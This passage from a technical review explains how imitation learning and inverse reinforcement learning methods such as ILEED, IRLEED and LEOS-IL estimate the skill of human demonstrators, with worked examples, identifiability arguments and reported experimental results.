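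σ⁻¹(ρ(s₀, i)/C₀) = Σₖ αₖ·σ⁻¹(ρ(sₖ, i)/Cₖ)

for every person i, where σ⁻¹ turns a skill back into a total. If no factors with C₀ different from 1 satisfy all these equations, whichever state we take as s₀, the true policy is the only solution.

Each person adds an equation, so adding people reduces the range of false solutions. Three states have three factors, and two people supply only two equations, which would normally leave a range of false solutions. The example avoids this only because both people are perfect in state 2 and never take the first action there. Each further state that depends on the same two abilities adds one factor, but also one equation for each person, so a few people could be enough in a large world.

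As before, every person must have some chance of visiting every state. Knowing the state vectors is the hardest condition to meet, because ILEED has to learn them. In the example, changing state 1's vector from (1, 0) to about (0.015, −0.043) gives the two people skills of 0.7 and 0.1 there without changing either ω. The sharper policy then fits perfectly again. With only two people and two abilities, a learned state vector can produce any pair of skills. The transition loss might discourage such vectors, but it doesn't rule them out.

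As before, this ambiguity doesn't change the order of the actions or the ranking of people within each state. Comparing skill between states is much less reliable. If everyone splits evenly at a fork, both turns may be good, or nobody may know the way.

### Three specialists in three rooms

To test state-dependent skill, Beliaev and colleagues joined three of their grid worlds, Unlock, Lava and Empty, into a sequence of rooms. Each of three demonstrators always followed a good trained policy in one room, but in the other two followed it only some of the time and otherwise acted at random. Demonstrators moved on to the next room even after failing. The researchers collected 10,000 state–action pairs and scored each learned policy by its average reward over the three rooms.

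ILEED was also tested with parts removed. One version gave each person a single skill for all rooms. Another kept the state vectors but ignored who had supplied each record.

| Good actions outside own room | Full ILEED | One skill per person | No identities | Cloning | Best demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
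| 100% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

When the demonstrators were almost useless outside their own rooms, full ILEED scored 0.70, well above the best demonstrator. It needed to account for both who was acting and which room they were in. Estimating a single skill per person helped little, because each person was good in one room and bad in two. Ignoring identities was no better than cloning, because knowing that many actions in a room are random doesn't show whose actions to copy.

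Cloning scored 0.10, far below the average demonstrator's 0.40. An expert probably crosses their own room quickly and then wanders around the others for a long time, so the records would contain much more wandering than skilled movement.

ILEED failed mostly in Unlock. In Beliaev and colleagues' example from the 1% setting, its policy opened the first door but not the second. If ILEED matched the good policy in Lava and Empty, an overall score of 0.70 would imply a score of only about 0.2 in Unlock.

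ILEED's advantage over the best demonstrator disappeared as the demonstrators improved. At 50% good actions, ILEED scored 0.86 and the best demonstrator scored 0.90. At 100%, ILEED scored 0.89 and the best demonstrator scored 0.94. Cloning also fell short at 100%, scoring 0.88, so the skill model probably didn't cause ILEED's shortfall there.

The result at 50% may also have another cause. ILEED used only two numbers per state and per person. Two numbers can represent three extreme specialists, whose vectors can point 120° apart, each towards one room and away from the other two, but they can't represent three people who are perfect in their own room and have a skill of exactly 0.5 in the others. A skill of 0.5 requires a total of zero, so the person's vector must be at right angles to the room's. In two dimensions, this would force all three people's vectors onto one line, and nobody could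 be an expert in any room.

Letting skill vary by state brought no gain in the other three experiments, so Beliaev and colleagues left it out of them. All of ILEED's results with human demonstrators therefore come from the version with fixed skill. The three-room test was also easy for the model, because the demonstrators' errors were random, as ILEED assumes, and their skill changed only between rooms. Human operators who repeat one short task, such as putting a nut on a rod, may have little opportunity to specialise.

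### A rationality coefficient for each state

The same idea applies to models with a shared reward. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposed replacing the single rationality coefficient β with a function of the state. Each state has a cost c(s), which is the same for everyone, and each person i has their own coefficient βᵢ(s). The probability of a path is proportional to

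exp(−Σ βᵢ(s)·c(s))

where the sum runs over the states on the path. Both c and βᵢ are weighted sums of the same state features, such as the distance to a wall. Fitting looks for one set of cost weights for the whole group and a separate set of β weights for each person.

Suppose a walker can choose between a route with no penalty and one that crosses a muddy square with a penalty of 2. A walker whose skill at the mud is β = 1 crosses it 12% of the time, and one with β = 0.25 crosses it 38% of the time. But a walker with β = 1 who minds mud less, with a penalty of 0.5, would also cross it 38% of the time. With only one person's records, we can't tell which explanation is right. We could swap the penalty weights with the β weights without changing the probability of any path.

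Lerner acknowledges this redundancy and relies on having several people who share a goal. The model attributes what they have in common to cost and their differences to skill, so it would treat a person who doesn't mind mud as someone who is bad at avoiding it.

Lerner planned to test the model on Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare meals together, but writes that "we failed to run these experiments to produce results". The data came from 88 people recruited online and covered eight kitchen layouts, with up to eight games from each player. Lerner intended to fit an ordinary Boltzmann model and the state-dependent model, train a policy on each learned reward, and compare the policies' scores in the game. A second test would have compared how well the models predicted players' actions. On a simulated grid, fitting did recover the weights that had generated the paths, but Lerner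 did not compile rigorous results.

According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods still require the designer to specify even a single β in advance.

### Planning depth in pedestrians and drivers

A more recent model has produced results with human data, though it varies how far ahead people plan from one state to another. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway.

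Their program learns one reward function and trains several policies on it. Each policy adds up the reward over a fixed number of future steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. For the pedestrians, the number of steps was 2, 3, 5 or 10, depending on the policy. The researchers then froze the policies and trained another network, the router, to set each policy's weight in each state. They fitted the router by maximum likelihood, so a policy gets more weight in states where it predicts people's actions better.

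The most useful comparison is with a version that had the same policies but kept their weights fixed throughout each episode. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched the participant's action in episodes held out from training.

| Method | Crossing (%) | Highway (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no limit on planning | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| Weights fixed within each episode | 61.7 | 67.5 |
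| Weights that vary by state | 64.7 | 71.8 |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9 | 79.4 |

Letting the weights vary by state improved the prediction of actions by three to four percentage points, which suggests that people change how they decide from moment to moment. Cloning predicted the actions even better, but it doesn't produce a reward function.

Planning depth is only loosely related to skill. When a vehicle was near, the shallower policies gained weight for pedestrians and the deeper ones gained weight for drivers, and neither change is obviously a mistake. The estimates for individuals were also unreliable. On the highway task, the measure of how much each person's depth changed near other cars scored only 0.17 to 0.28 for consistency between training runs.

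### Hard states and weak people

Suppose Dana drives only on ice and makes many errors, while Eli drives only on dry roads and makes few. Dana may be a bad driver, or ice may be hard for everyone. ILEED can fit both explanations equally well, because the likelihood depends only on Dana's skill on ice, which is low in both cases. It may also learn the same policy for driving on ice. The difference matters when we score the two drivers, or when Dana starts driving on dry roads and the program has to weight her new demonstrations. A third driver who uses both kinds of road would help distinguish the explanations.

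Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning situations at random. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), 4,900 people each played 20 games drawn at random from a pool of 2,416. Each game had two players, two choices per player and a table of payoffs. The 93,460 decisions amount to about 39 per game, so a game with many errors was probably hard, rather than assigned to weak players by chance.

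Zhu and colleagues fitted a Boltzmann-type rule and scored it on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and an unrestricted neural network gets 100%. A model with the same noise in every game scored 82%. The score rose to 96% when a network predicted from the payoffs how noisy the players would be and how noisy they would expect their opponents to be. The second model also assumed one more step of reasoning about the opponent, so not all of the gain came from varying the noise. People also took longer over games the model rated as harder, though the correlation was only 0.21. The study looked only at differences between games, so the model gives everyone the same noise in a given game.

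If such a model were used to measure trust, it would discount an expert's choices in a hard game as heavily as a novice's. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection about training language models on human preferences in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. People compare pairs of answers, and β controls how much each comparison counts. If β depends only on the question, lowering it for a question that tempts most people into a fallacy also discounts the correct choice of someone with statistical training. Horter and colleagues therefore set β for each comparison, using a language model to judge whether the chosen answer shows a cognitive bias. This requires a judge that can recognise a bad answer, and ILEED is meant to work without that knowledge.

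Demonstrators are rarely assigned to states at random, because their own actions determine which states they reach. Pan and colleagues argue that if demonstrators visit only partly overlapping regions, ILEED's state vectors and skill estimates can become severely biased. They add that fitting the policy, state vectors and person vectors together can be unstable. They cite ILEED's low rewards in their experiments as evidence, but those could have other causes, such as demonstrators whose mistakes were not random. Still, Beliaev and colleagues also list incomplete exploration as a limitation, and they did not check whether the skills ILEED recovers match the true ones when skill varies by state.

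Estimating state-dependent skill also requires more evidence about each person. ILEED's two-number version doubles the parameters per person, and Lerner's model needs a weight for every state feature. If someone demonstrates a three-part task ten times, the program has to estimate a separate skill level for each part from only ten attempts at it.

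## Skill as a rationality coefficient in inverse reinforcement learning

A single skill number per person can still allow that person's error rate to vary between situations. If the number is the β of the Boltzmann rule, people make fewer mistakes where a mistake loses more reward. The program then estimates one reward function for the whole group and one βᵢ for each person i. Because this method derives action probabilities from the reward function instead of fitting them directly as ILEED does, the program usually also needs to know or simulate what each action leads to.

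### Small mistakes and disasters

Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 picks them with probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and almost 0. Someone who follows ILEED's guessing rule and picks the best action just as often picks each of the other two with probability 0.13. On average, the guesser loses about 1.5 points per choice, while the Boltzmann chooser loses 0.27.

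The Boltzmann rule suits a person who can't always tell the best move from the second best, but it fits poorly when someone is usually careful and occasionally drops the tool. Suppose a person takes the best action 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. The guessing rule fits this exactly, with a skill of 0.85. The best-fitting Boltzmann rule has a β of 0.37 and predicts the best action only 58% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a compromise, in which people follow the Boltzmann rule 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random.

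Maximum likelihood gives β = 0.37 because it matches the model's average value to that of the person's choices, 9.45. As in Jeon and colleagues' justification of the rule, β measures how much reward a person loses on average, in the units of that reward.

### The scale of the reward

When the reward is unknown, its scale is also unknown, so the records determine only the ratio between people's β's. For the two walkers at the muddy square, a penalty of 2 with β's of 1 and 0.25 fits the records exactly as well as a penalty of 4 with β's of 0.5 and 0.125.

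This makes no difference to a robot that always takes the best action, since doubling a reward function doesn't change which action is best. It does matter if we want to add the learned reward to a known penalty, such as one for wear on a motor, or compare values of β from different tasks.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study the same ambiguity in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. They use the temperature τ = 1/β. For a Boltzmann chooser, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the difference in their values divided by τ. If values are weighted sums of known features, ordinary regression on these logarithms gives the weights divided by τ. Virk and colleagues assume that the weight vector has length 1, which determines τ. For example, if the regression gives (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, then τ must be 2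 and the weights (0.6, 0.8). This solution is unique if the features vary enough for the regression to have a single answer and the players don't choose uniformly at random.

If the true weight vector has length 5 instead of 1, the estimates of τ and the weights are both five times too small, but the weights keep their proportions. In simulated games with a true τ of 2, Virk and colleagues measured the distance between the estimated and true weights. It was 0.12 when they estimated τ, 0.14 when they supplied the correct τ, 0.50 when they assumed τ = 1 and 1.04 when they assumed τ = 4. The last two errors are almost entirely due to scale. Assuming τ = 1 instead of 2 halves all the weights, which moves a vector of length 1 by 0.5.

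Fixing the length is only a convention. According to the survey, finding a person's actual β requires a task whose reward the experimenter already knows (a calibration reward).

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, even when β is known, a Boltzmann policy determines the reward only up to two kinds of change. One, potential shaping, adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts an equivalent amount on leaving it. The other redistributes reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Neither changes which actions are optimal, as long as the actions keep the same consequences.

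### Why a single β distorts the reward

If all demonstrators have the same rationality coefficient β, guessing it wrong only rescales the inferred reward. Fitting a single β to demonstrators who differ in skill also distorts the relative values of actions.

For example, suppose three actions are worth 2, 1 and 0, and two people with β's of 3 and 0.3 supply equal amounts of data. Together they pick the actions 69%, 19% and 12% of the time. Fitting a single β to these percentages would make the gap between the best and middle actions about three times the gap between the middle and worst ones, when the gaps are actually equal. A gamble with an even chance of the best or the worst outcome is worth the same as the middle action, but the gamble would have a clearly higher value under the learned reward. Fitting a separate β for each person avoids this error, because each person's choices imply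 equal gaps.

### IRLEED's two kinds of error

A demonstrator may also be pursuing slightly the wrong goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) introduced IRLEED, which gives each demonstrator a rationality coefficient β and a personal error in the reward. ILEED can't represent errors in the reward because it treats every mistake as random.

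In the basic version, the reward is a weighted sum of features f(s, a), such as reaching the goal or stepping in mud. The shared weights are θ, and person i acts on the weights θ + εᵢ. Someone who minds mud too little has a positive error on the mud feature. Beliaev and Pedarsani describe β as a person's precision, and a person with a smaller ε as more accurate.

IRLEED builds on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, as VILD does, and uses "soft" values for states:

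V(s) = (1/βᵢ)·log Σ exp(βᵢ·Q(s, a))

The soft value is slightly higher than the value of the best action, and the difference is larger when several actions are nearly as good. At β = 1, a state with two actions worth 10 each has a soft value of 10.7.

Fitting maximises the likelihood of all the demonstrations. Let gᵢ be the average feature totals in person i's demonstrations, minus the totals that the current model predicts for that person. The gradients, which show how the log-likelihood L responds to a small change in each parameter, are

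∇θ L = Σ βᵢ·gᵢ

∇εᵢ L = βᵢ·gᵢ

∂L/∂βᵢ = (θ + εᵢ)·gᵢ

Suppose mud is the only feature, and a person's perceived weight on it is −2. The model predicts 0.3 muddy squares per trip, but the person's demonstrations average 0.1, so the gap g is −0.2. The update lowers the shared weight, making mud look worse. The person contributes −0.2 to the shared weight's gradient if their β is 1, but only −0.05 if it is 0.25 and the gap is the same. The person's own error ε also falls, but it is fitted only to that person's behaviour. β rises, because its gradient is (−2)(−0.2) = 0.4. The person collected more of their perceived reward than the model predicted, so they must be more precise than it assumed.

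The update for β uses the person's own perceived reward, which may be wrong. Someone who pursues the wrong goal very consistently will get a high β, which gives their demonstrations more weight in the update of θ. So β alone does not measure skill in IRLEED. We also need to know the size of the person's ε, which the demonstrations don't determine.

### Why the likelihood cannot separate θ, ε and β

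Beliaev and Pedarsani derive the gradients in their Lemma 4.2 by combining the three parameters into one vector per person:

uᵢ = βᵢ(θ + εᵢ)

This works because multiplying all of person i's soft values by βᵢ gives the soft values of someone with a β of 1 and reward weights uᵢ. The two people behave identically. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to uᵢ is gᵢ, and the chain rule then gives the three formulas above.

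The likelihood therefore depends only on the u's. The two walkers at the mud have u's of −2 and −0.5, and every row of this table fits their behaviour perfectly.

| Shared weight θ | β's of the two walkers | Errors ε of the two walkers |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 and 0.25 | 0 and 0 |
| −2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.5 |
| −1.25 | 1 and 1 | −0.75 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | −5 and −3.5 |

In the first row, the second walker is careless. In the second row, the same walker is careful but doesn't mind mud enough. In the third, one walker minds mud too much and the other too little. In the last, mud is good and both walkers are badly mistaken about it.

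The same trick works for any number of people and features. If we choose any θ, set every β to 1, and set each εᵢ to uᵢ − θ, the likelihood is as high as it can be. Beliaev and Pedarsani state in Proposition 4.1 that the true θ is not the only maximiser, but this construction shows the stronger result that every θ is one.

They acknowledge that nothing in the likelihood stops the model from learning a shared reward of zero and a completely different personal reward for each demonstrator. They also say they can't guarantee that the model will recover the true reward, or even estimate it better than standard inverse reinforcement learning does.

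Without the personal errors, each uᵢ would equal βᵢθ, so every demonstrator's vector would have to point in the same direction. Data could contradict that, and only the scale would remain unknown.

### How IRLEED chooses among the explanations

IRLEED's neural-network version adds a penalty on the squared size of the personal errors. The sums of squares for the rows in the table above are 0, 2.25, 1.125 and 37.25, so the penalty favours the first row.

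However, this works only if something fixes the scale. If we divide θ and both errors in the last row by 100 and multiply the β's by 100, the walkers' behaviour stays the same and the penalty falls to 0.004. The explanation that mud is good would then have a lower penalty than either of the two middle rows. The full objective contains another penalty, but it applies to β times the perceived reward, which is the same for all these explanations.

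In practice, the method depends heavily on the starting values and the order of the updates. In the gridworld version, Beliaev and Pedarsani updated θ until it settled before changing any β or ε, and went through this cycle twice. In their Atari experiments, they held the β's and errors fixed for the first 300,000 of a million training steps. In the control tasks, all the β's started at the same value, and the networks for the personal errors had a learning rate one tenth of the main network's.

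The shared reward therefore explains as much of the behaviour as it can, and the personal parameters explain the rest. This is reasonable if people's errors roughly cancel out. For instance, if all the β's stayed at 1, the penalty on errors would make θ the average of the u's, as in the third row. That average is a good estimate when some people mind mud too much and others too little. But if most of the novices cut the same corner, the shared reward will probably favour cutting it.

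### IRLEED's results

Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that standard maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, given equal amounts of data from everyone, produces a policy that earns exactly the demonstrators' average reward. This is because it reproduces their average feature totals. (A robot that always takes the best action under the learned reward can do better than that.)

They first compared IRLEED with this standard method on a gridworld. Each dataset had five simulated demonstrators with 40 trajectories each. The researchers drew the β's from ranges with upper limits from 0.4 to 5, and the reward errors from normal distributions centred on zero. They tested 121 combinations of these settings, with 100 random seeds for each. IRLEED's policies earned 30.3% more reward on average. The gain was greatest when reward errors were large, especially if the β's were also high. When the β's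 were low, both methods could do well.

So the personal errors probably contributed more to this gain than the β's. The test also suited IRLEED, because the demonstrators followed its model exactly and their errors averaged to zero.

The next test used two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), with three demonstrators per dataset. Some demonstrators were noisy, with randomly drawn β's, and some had errors in their action values, generated by a randomly initialised network. The table gives the Lunar Lander results when the methods learned from recordings alone. A score of 1 equals the best demonstrator's. The standard method here is inverse soft-Q learning (IQ), which this version of IRLEED builds on.

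| Demonstrators | ILEED | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, with value errors | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Noisy only | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Value errors only | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Neither | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

IRLEED did best whenever the demonstrators were flawed, and its lead was by far the largest when they had both flaws. The second row is the clearest evidence for giving each demonstrator a separate β, since the demonstrators there differed only in noise. ILEED did worse than IQ when value errors were the only flaw, as we might expect, since it models only random noise.

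On Cartpole, IRLEED scored 1.56 when demonstrators had both noise and value errors, against 1.38 for ILEED and 0.96 for IQ. With value errors only, IRLEED and ILEED tied at 1.05. A β means little without its scale, since noisy demonstrators had β's between 0 and 1 on Cartpole but between 0 and 100 on Lunar Lander.

Beliaev and Pedarsani ran a test with human data on the Atari games Space Invaders and Qbert. They combined recordings of a trained program and skilled human players, and treated each source as one demonstrator.

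| Training data | ILEED | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, program only | 783 | 754 | 768 |
| Space Invaders, humans only | 110 | 179 | 123 |
| Space Invaders, both | 802 | 755 | 910 |
| Qbert, program only | 5,926 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Qbert, humans only | 0 | 809 | 1,087 |
| Qbert, both | 5,511 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

Adding the human data raised IRLEED's scores by 18% and 16%, but barely changed IQ's. When trained on both sources, IRLEED scored 17% higher than IQ on average over the two games. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

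This is little evidence about human skill, however. The humans outscored the program, averaging 1,801 points on Space Invaders and 17,340 on Qbert in their recorded games, compared with 1,285 and 14,760. Policies trained only on the human data did badly because the recordings came from a web browser, with different colours and a different frame rate. If IRLEED discounted the humans, it was responding to this mismatch. An estimated β can reflect anything that makes one source harder to predict than another.

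The last test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The demonstrators were a well-trained policy that earned 3,457, a partly trained one that earned 2,121 and a barely trained one that earned 216. IRLEED learned better than IQ from the three together because its personal parameters reduced the harm from bad demonstrations, but both methods did better when trained on the best demonstrator alone.

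### What a wrong β costs

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured β for one person at a time using four calibration rewards, which are known reward functions. The tasks took place on grids where the colours of the squares determined the reward. For each calibration reward, they told a real or simulated person what the colours were worth and asked for five responses, such as demonstrations. They fitted β to these responses, then used it to infer an unknown reward from five further responses. They judged each inferred reward by its regret, the amount of true reward a robot loses by acting on it.

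With simulated Boltzmann choosers, the fitted β worked almost as well as the true one. Assuming β = 1 worked much worse when the choosers were noisier than β = 1 implies, but did little harm when they were less noisy.

For example, suppose a robot knows that one of two exits is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which. The north exit is the good one, and a person with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time. In five choices, this person goes north twice and south three times. (The bad exit gets the majority in about one in eight sets of five choices.) If the robot assumes β = 1, it concludes that south is better with odds of 2.7 to 1. If it assumes β = 5, the odds are 148 to 1, and if it assumes β = 0.2, they are only 1.2 to 1. The robot that assumes β = 5 is overconfident and will gamble on the south exit, while the others may look for a compromise.

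Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain this asymmetry. Proposition 2 is that the robot's belief concentrates on fewer reward functions as the assumed β grows. In the limit, the robot rejects every reward function under which the person's choice was not the best. Proposition 3 is that if a person's choice falls short of the best by Δ, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−βΔ). When Δ = 1, this bound is 37% if the robot assumes β = 1 but 0.7% if it assumes β = 5, so a single mistake can count heavily against the true reward.

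Proposition 1, which is meant to show that underestimating β is safe, is not true in general. It states that if a person never errs, the true reward has the highest likelihood whatever β the robot assumes, but the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule. Suppose three actions are truly worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and the person picks the best one. If the robot assumes β = 1, this choice has a probability of 0.44 under the true values but 0.58 under the false values 1, 0 and 0, so the false values fit better.

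The simulations are better evidence that a low β does little harm. Still, a robot that assumes a low β learns less from each choice. In the example with the exits, a robot that assumed β = 0.2 would be only 73% sure of the north exit after seeing the person choose it five times out of five.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a more recent experiment with a similar result. The experiment used gridworld demonstrators with four levels of β, and a program learned from each kind while assuming each of the four values in turn. With few demonstrations, the program did best when it assumed a β below the true one. With more demonstrations, assuming the correct β mattered more, but a slight underestimate was still better than an overestimate.

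### When people are biased rather than noisy

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who made systematic errors. Some cared too little about the future, some cared too much about the most intense moments, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Fitting β reduced regret for the first two groups but not for the third. The fitted β was about the same for every reward when people were short-sighted, but it changed with the reward when they were optimistic, so a β measured on one task was a poor estimate of the β for another.

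In their study with real people, seven participants each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. In a comparison, the person chose the better of two routes. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard by having the controls sometimes slip. They fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth. The fitted β gave better results than assuming β = 1 for demonstrations, but it made little difference for comparisons because people answered those almost perfectly.

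The improvement was particularly large when the program could choose which kind of question to ask. In simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when β was high, and less informative when it was low. A person giving a demonstration chooses among a huge number of routes, many of which reveal little about the reward, while a comparison limits a careless person to two routes that the program picked for their usefulness.

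Calibration works only if people can adopt the reward they are given, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult outside simple settings. Calibration also can't help with an existing collection of demonstrations unless the demonstrators are still available to do another task.

### A prior on how near-optimal people are

We could also drop β and make assumptions directly about how much reward demonstrators lose. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf compared these two approaches in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011).

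Their first model uses the Boltzmann rule. Each demonstration has its own β, drawn from a distribution that the program estimates for the whole group. The rewards of the states are positive and add up to 1, which fixes the scale. The demonstrations may also have different rewards, drawn from a common distribution. But they considered the Boltzmann rule "rather awkward and hard to justify", and proposed a second model without it.

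The second model starts by estimating each person's policy from their actions, without considering rewards. For each plausible policy and each candidate reward, the program calculates the policy's loss, which is the most the policy falls short of the best possible policy from any starting state. The user supplies a prior over the size of this loss. For each possible limit on the loss, the program gives equal probability to every reward under which the policy's loss is below the limit. It then averages these probabilities over the limits, weighted by the prior, and over the plausible policies.

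Suppose a person's policy would have a loss of 0.1 under reward A, 0.5 under B and 2 under C. The limit on the person's loss has an exponential prior with a mean of 1, which favours small limits. If the limit is between 0.1 and 0.5, only A is possible. If it is between 0.5 and 2, A and B are equally likely, and if it is above 2, all three are. Averaging over the limits gives A a probability of 64%, B 31% and C 5%.

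This model doesn't require us to specify what form people's mistakes take. An occasional disaster and a steady series of small errors count the same if they lead to the same loss. However, we can interpret a loss of 0.5 only if we know the scale of the rewards, so the user has to supply that scale here as well.

In a small test with a chain of five states, the second model consistently beat simple imitation once there was enough data, while the Boltzmann model improved slowly. This slow improvement may be due to how the model was fitted rather than to the Boltzmann rule itself. The program drew random guesses from the prior, and with more data, fewer of those guesses come close to explaining the behaviour.

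### Ruling out rewards without a model of mistakes

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, also work with losses, but use firm limits instead of a prior. For each demonstrator, the user declares the most reward that person could be losing. The program keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit, and Kim and colleagues call these functions the feasible reward set.

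Suppose there are two actions, left and right, whose rewards are positive and add up to 1, and left is truly better. Each demonstrator has a limit on how much reward they lose, on average, compared with always taking the better action. The first goes left 70% of the time and has a limit of 0.3. If right were better, this person would lose 0.7 times the gap between the rewards, so the gap couldn't exceed 0.43. The second goes left 90% of the time and has a limit of 0.1, which reduces the largest possible gap to 0.11. The third goes left only 10% of the time and has a limit of 0.9. This person would lose at most 0.1 if right were better, so their choices don't rule out any of the possible rewards.

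A crowd of people like the third could not change this result, but it could change the result of a likelihood model. Kim and colleagues prove this for a maximum-entropy method in which the user fixes the β's in advance. In their example, one demonstrator nearly always takes the good action and many others always take the bad one. If there are enough of the others, the method learns that the bad action is better.

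They did not test IRLEED, which fits its β's, but fitting them wouldn't help here. A β measures agreement with a shared reward, and consistently bad demonstrators can agree with each other. The fit could give the majority the β of a perfect demonstrator and the good demonstrator the β of a random one, which would make the records more probable than the correct β's would.

The feasible-set approach avoids this by assuming more about the demonstrators. The user has to supply a limit for each demonstrator, which is much of what models of hidden skill are designed to estimate. A limit that is too low may rule out the true reward, and one that is too high may rule out almost nothing. One of the recovery theorems requires the limits to be nearly exact for the demonstrators who rule out the wrong rewards, but it doesn't require any demonstrator to be close to optimal, provided that together they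 cover enough of the task.

Even with good limits, the feasible set always contains a useless reward function that values every action equally. The program therefore picks the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be bad, such as acting at random.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where the best policy required knowing how to use all of them. Each demonstrator knew only one. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the learned reward, so lower is better. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With the maximum-entropy method, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550.

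The comparison method set β = 1 for every demonstrator, so the experiment didn't test estimated skill. Separate β's would probably have made little difference, because these demonstrators were about equally good overall and differed in which portal they knew. ILEED, which lets skill vary by state, is a closer comparison for this kind of task.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to judge solutions to arithmetic problems. Solving a problem meant calling the right tools in order, and each of five demonstrators knew how to use only one tool. The trained model preferred the correct solution to a nearly correct one 64% of the time when it learned from one demonstrator and 75% when it learned from all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

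When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them while checking performance on validation data. That requires some way to recognise good performance, which unlabelled demonstrations don't provide.

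## Skill as the share of actions drawn from a good policy

LEOS-IL, introduced by Pan and colleagues in 2026, needs an expert to judge only a handful of actions. It assumes that everyone mixes the same two kinds of behaviour, one good and one poor, in different proportions. Person i's skill, αᵢ, is the proportion of their actions that comes from the good behaviour. Unlike ILEED's mistakes, the poor behaviour doesn't have to be random. If the weaker operators on the nut task all drag the nut along the table instead of lifting it, LEOS-IL can treat dragging as the poor behaviour.

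Let G(s, a) be how often a state–action pair turns up when the good policy controls the robot, and B(s, a) how often it turns up under the poor policy. Person i's records then follow

αᵢ·G(s, a) + (1 − αᵢ)·B(s, a)

G and B cover states as well as actions, so visiting a state that only the good policy reaches is evidence of good behaviour. ILEED does not use this evidence because it models only which action someone takes in a given state.

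*Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020) describes an earlier method, RIL, which used the same mixture with a single share for the whole collection and assumed that more than half of the data was good. LEOS-IL gives each person a separate share and doesn't need most of the data to be good.

### Why identity carries information about quality

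Suppose 80% of Fay's actions and 20% of Gus's are good, and each supplies 100 state–action pairs. Fay accounts for 80 of the 100 good pairs and 20 of the 100 poor ones. If only the good policy lifts the nut and only the poor one drags it, a classifier that learns to predict who produced each pair will give Fay an 80% probability for lifting and 20% for dragging. The classifier therefore separates good from poor behaviour without quality labels.

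Some pairs, such as closing the gripper, occur under both policies. If a pair is good with probability f, it came from Fay with probability 0.2 + 0.6f. So if the classifier gives a 65% probability that the pair came from Fay, the pair is good with probability 75%.

If Fay and Gus were both 50% good, each would supply half of the lifting and half of the dragging, so the correct prediction would be 50% for every pair, however much data they supplied. The same would be true if both were 80% good. LEOS-IL therefore depends on differences between people, not on which behaviour is more common overall, and it can't detect a bad habit that everyone has to the same degree.

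This idea comes from research on classifying unlabelled data. *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proved that a single unlabelled collection doesn't allow an unbiased estimate of a classifier's error, but two collections with different, known shares of positive examples do. *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification* (Lu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) extended this to any number of collections by training a classifier to predict which collection each example came from. LEOS-IL treats each demonstrator's records as one collection.

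Its network outputs one score f for each pair, and a fixed formula turns that score into a probability for each person:

P(i | s, a) = μᵢ[αᵢf + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − f)] / Σⱼ μⱼ[αⱼf + (1 − αⱼ)(1 − f)]

Here μᵢ is the fraction of the data that person i supplied. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the recorded identities as well as possible. The score is the probability that the pair is good if good and poor pairs are equally common. (The general formula lets the user choose another proportion, but Pan and colleagues fixed it at one half.)

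### Estimating the shares

The formula requires the shares, which are unknown, so LEOS-IL starts with random values between 0.1 and 0.9. It then trains the network for a while, sets each αᵢ to the fraction of person i's pairs that score above 0.5, and repeats these two steps many times.

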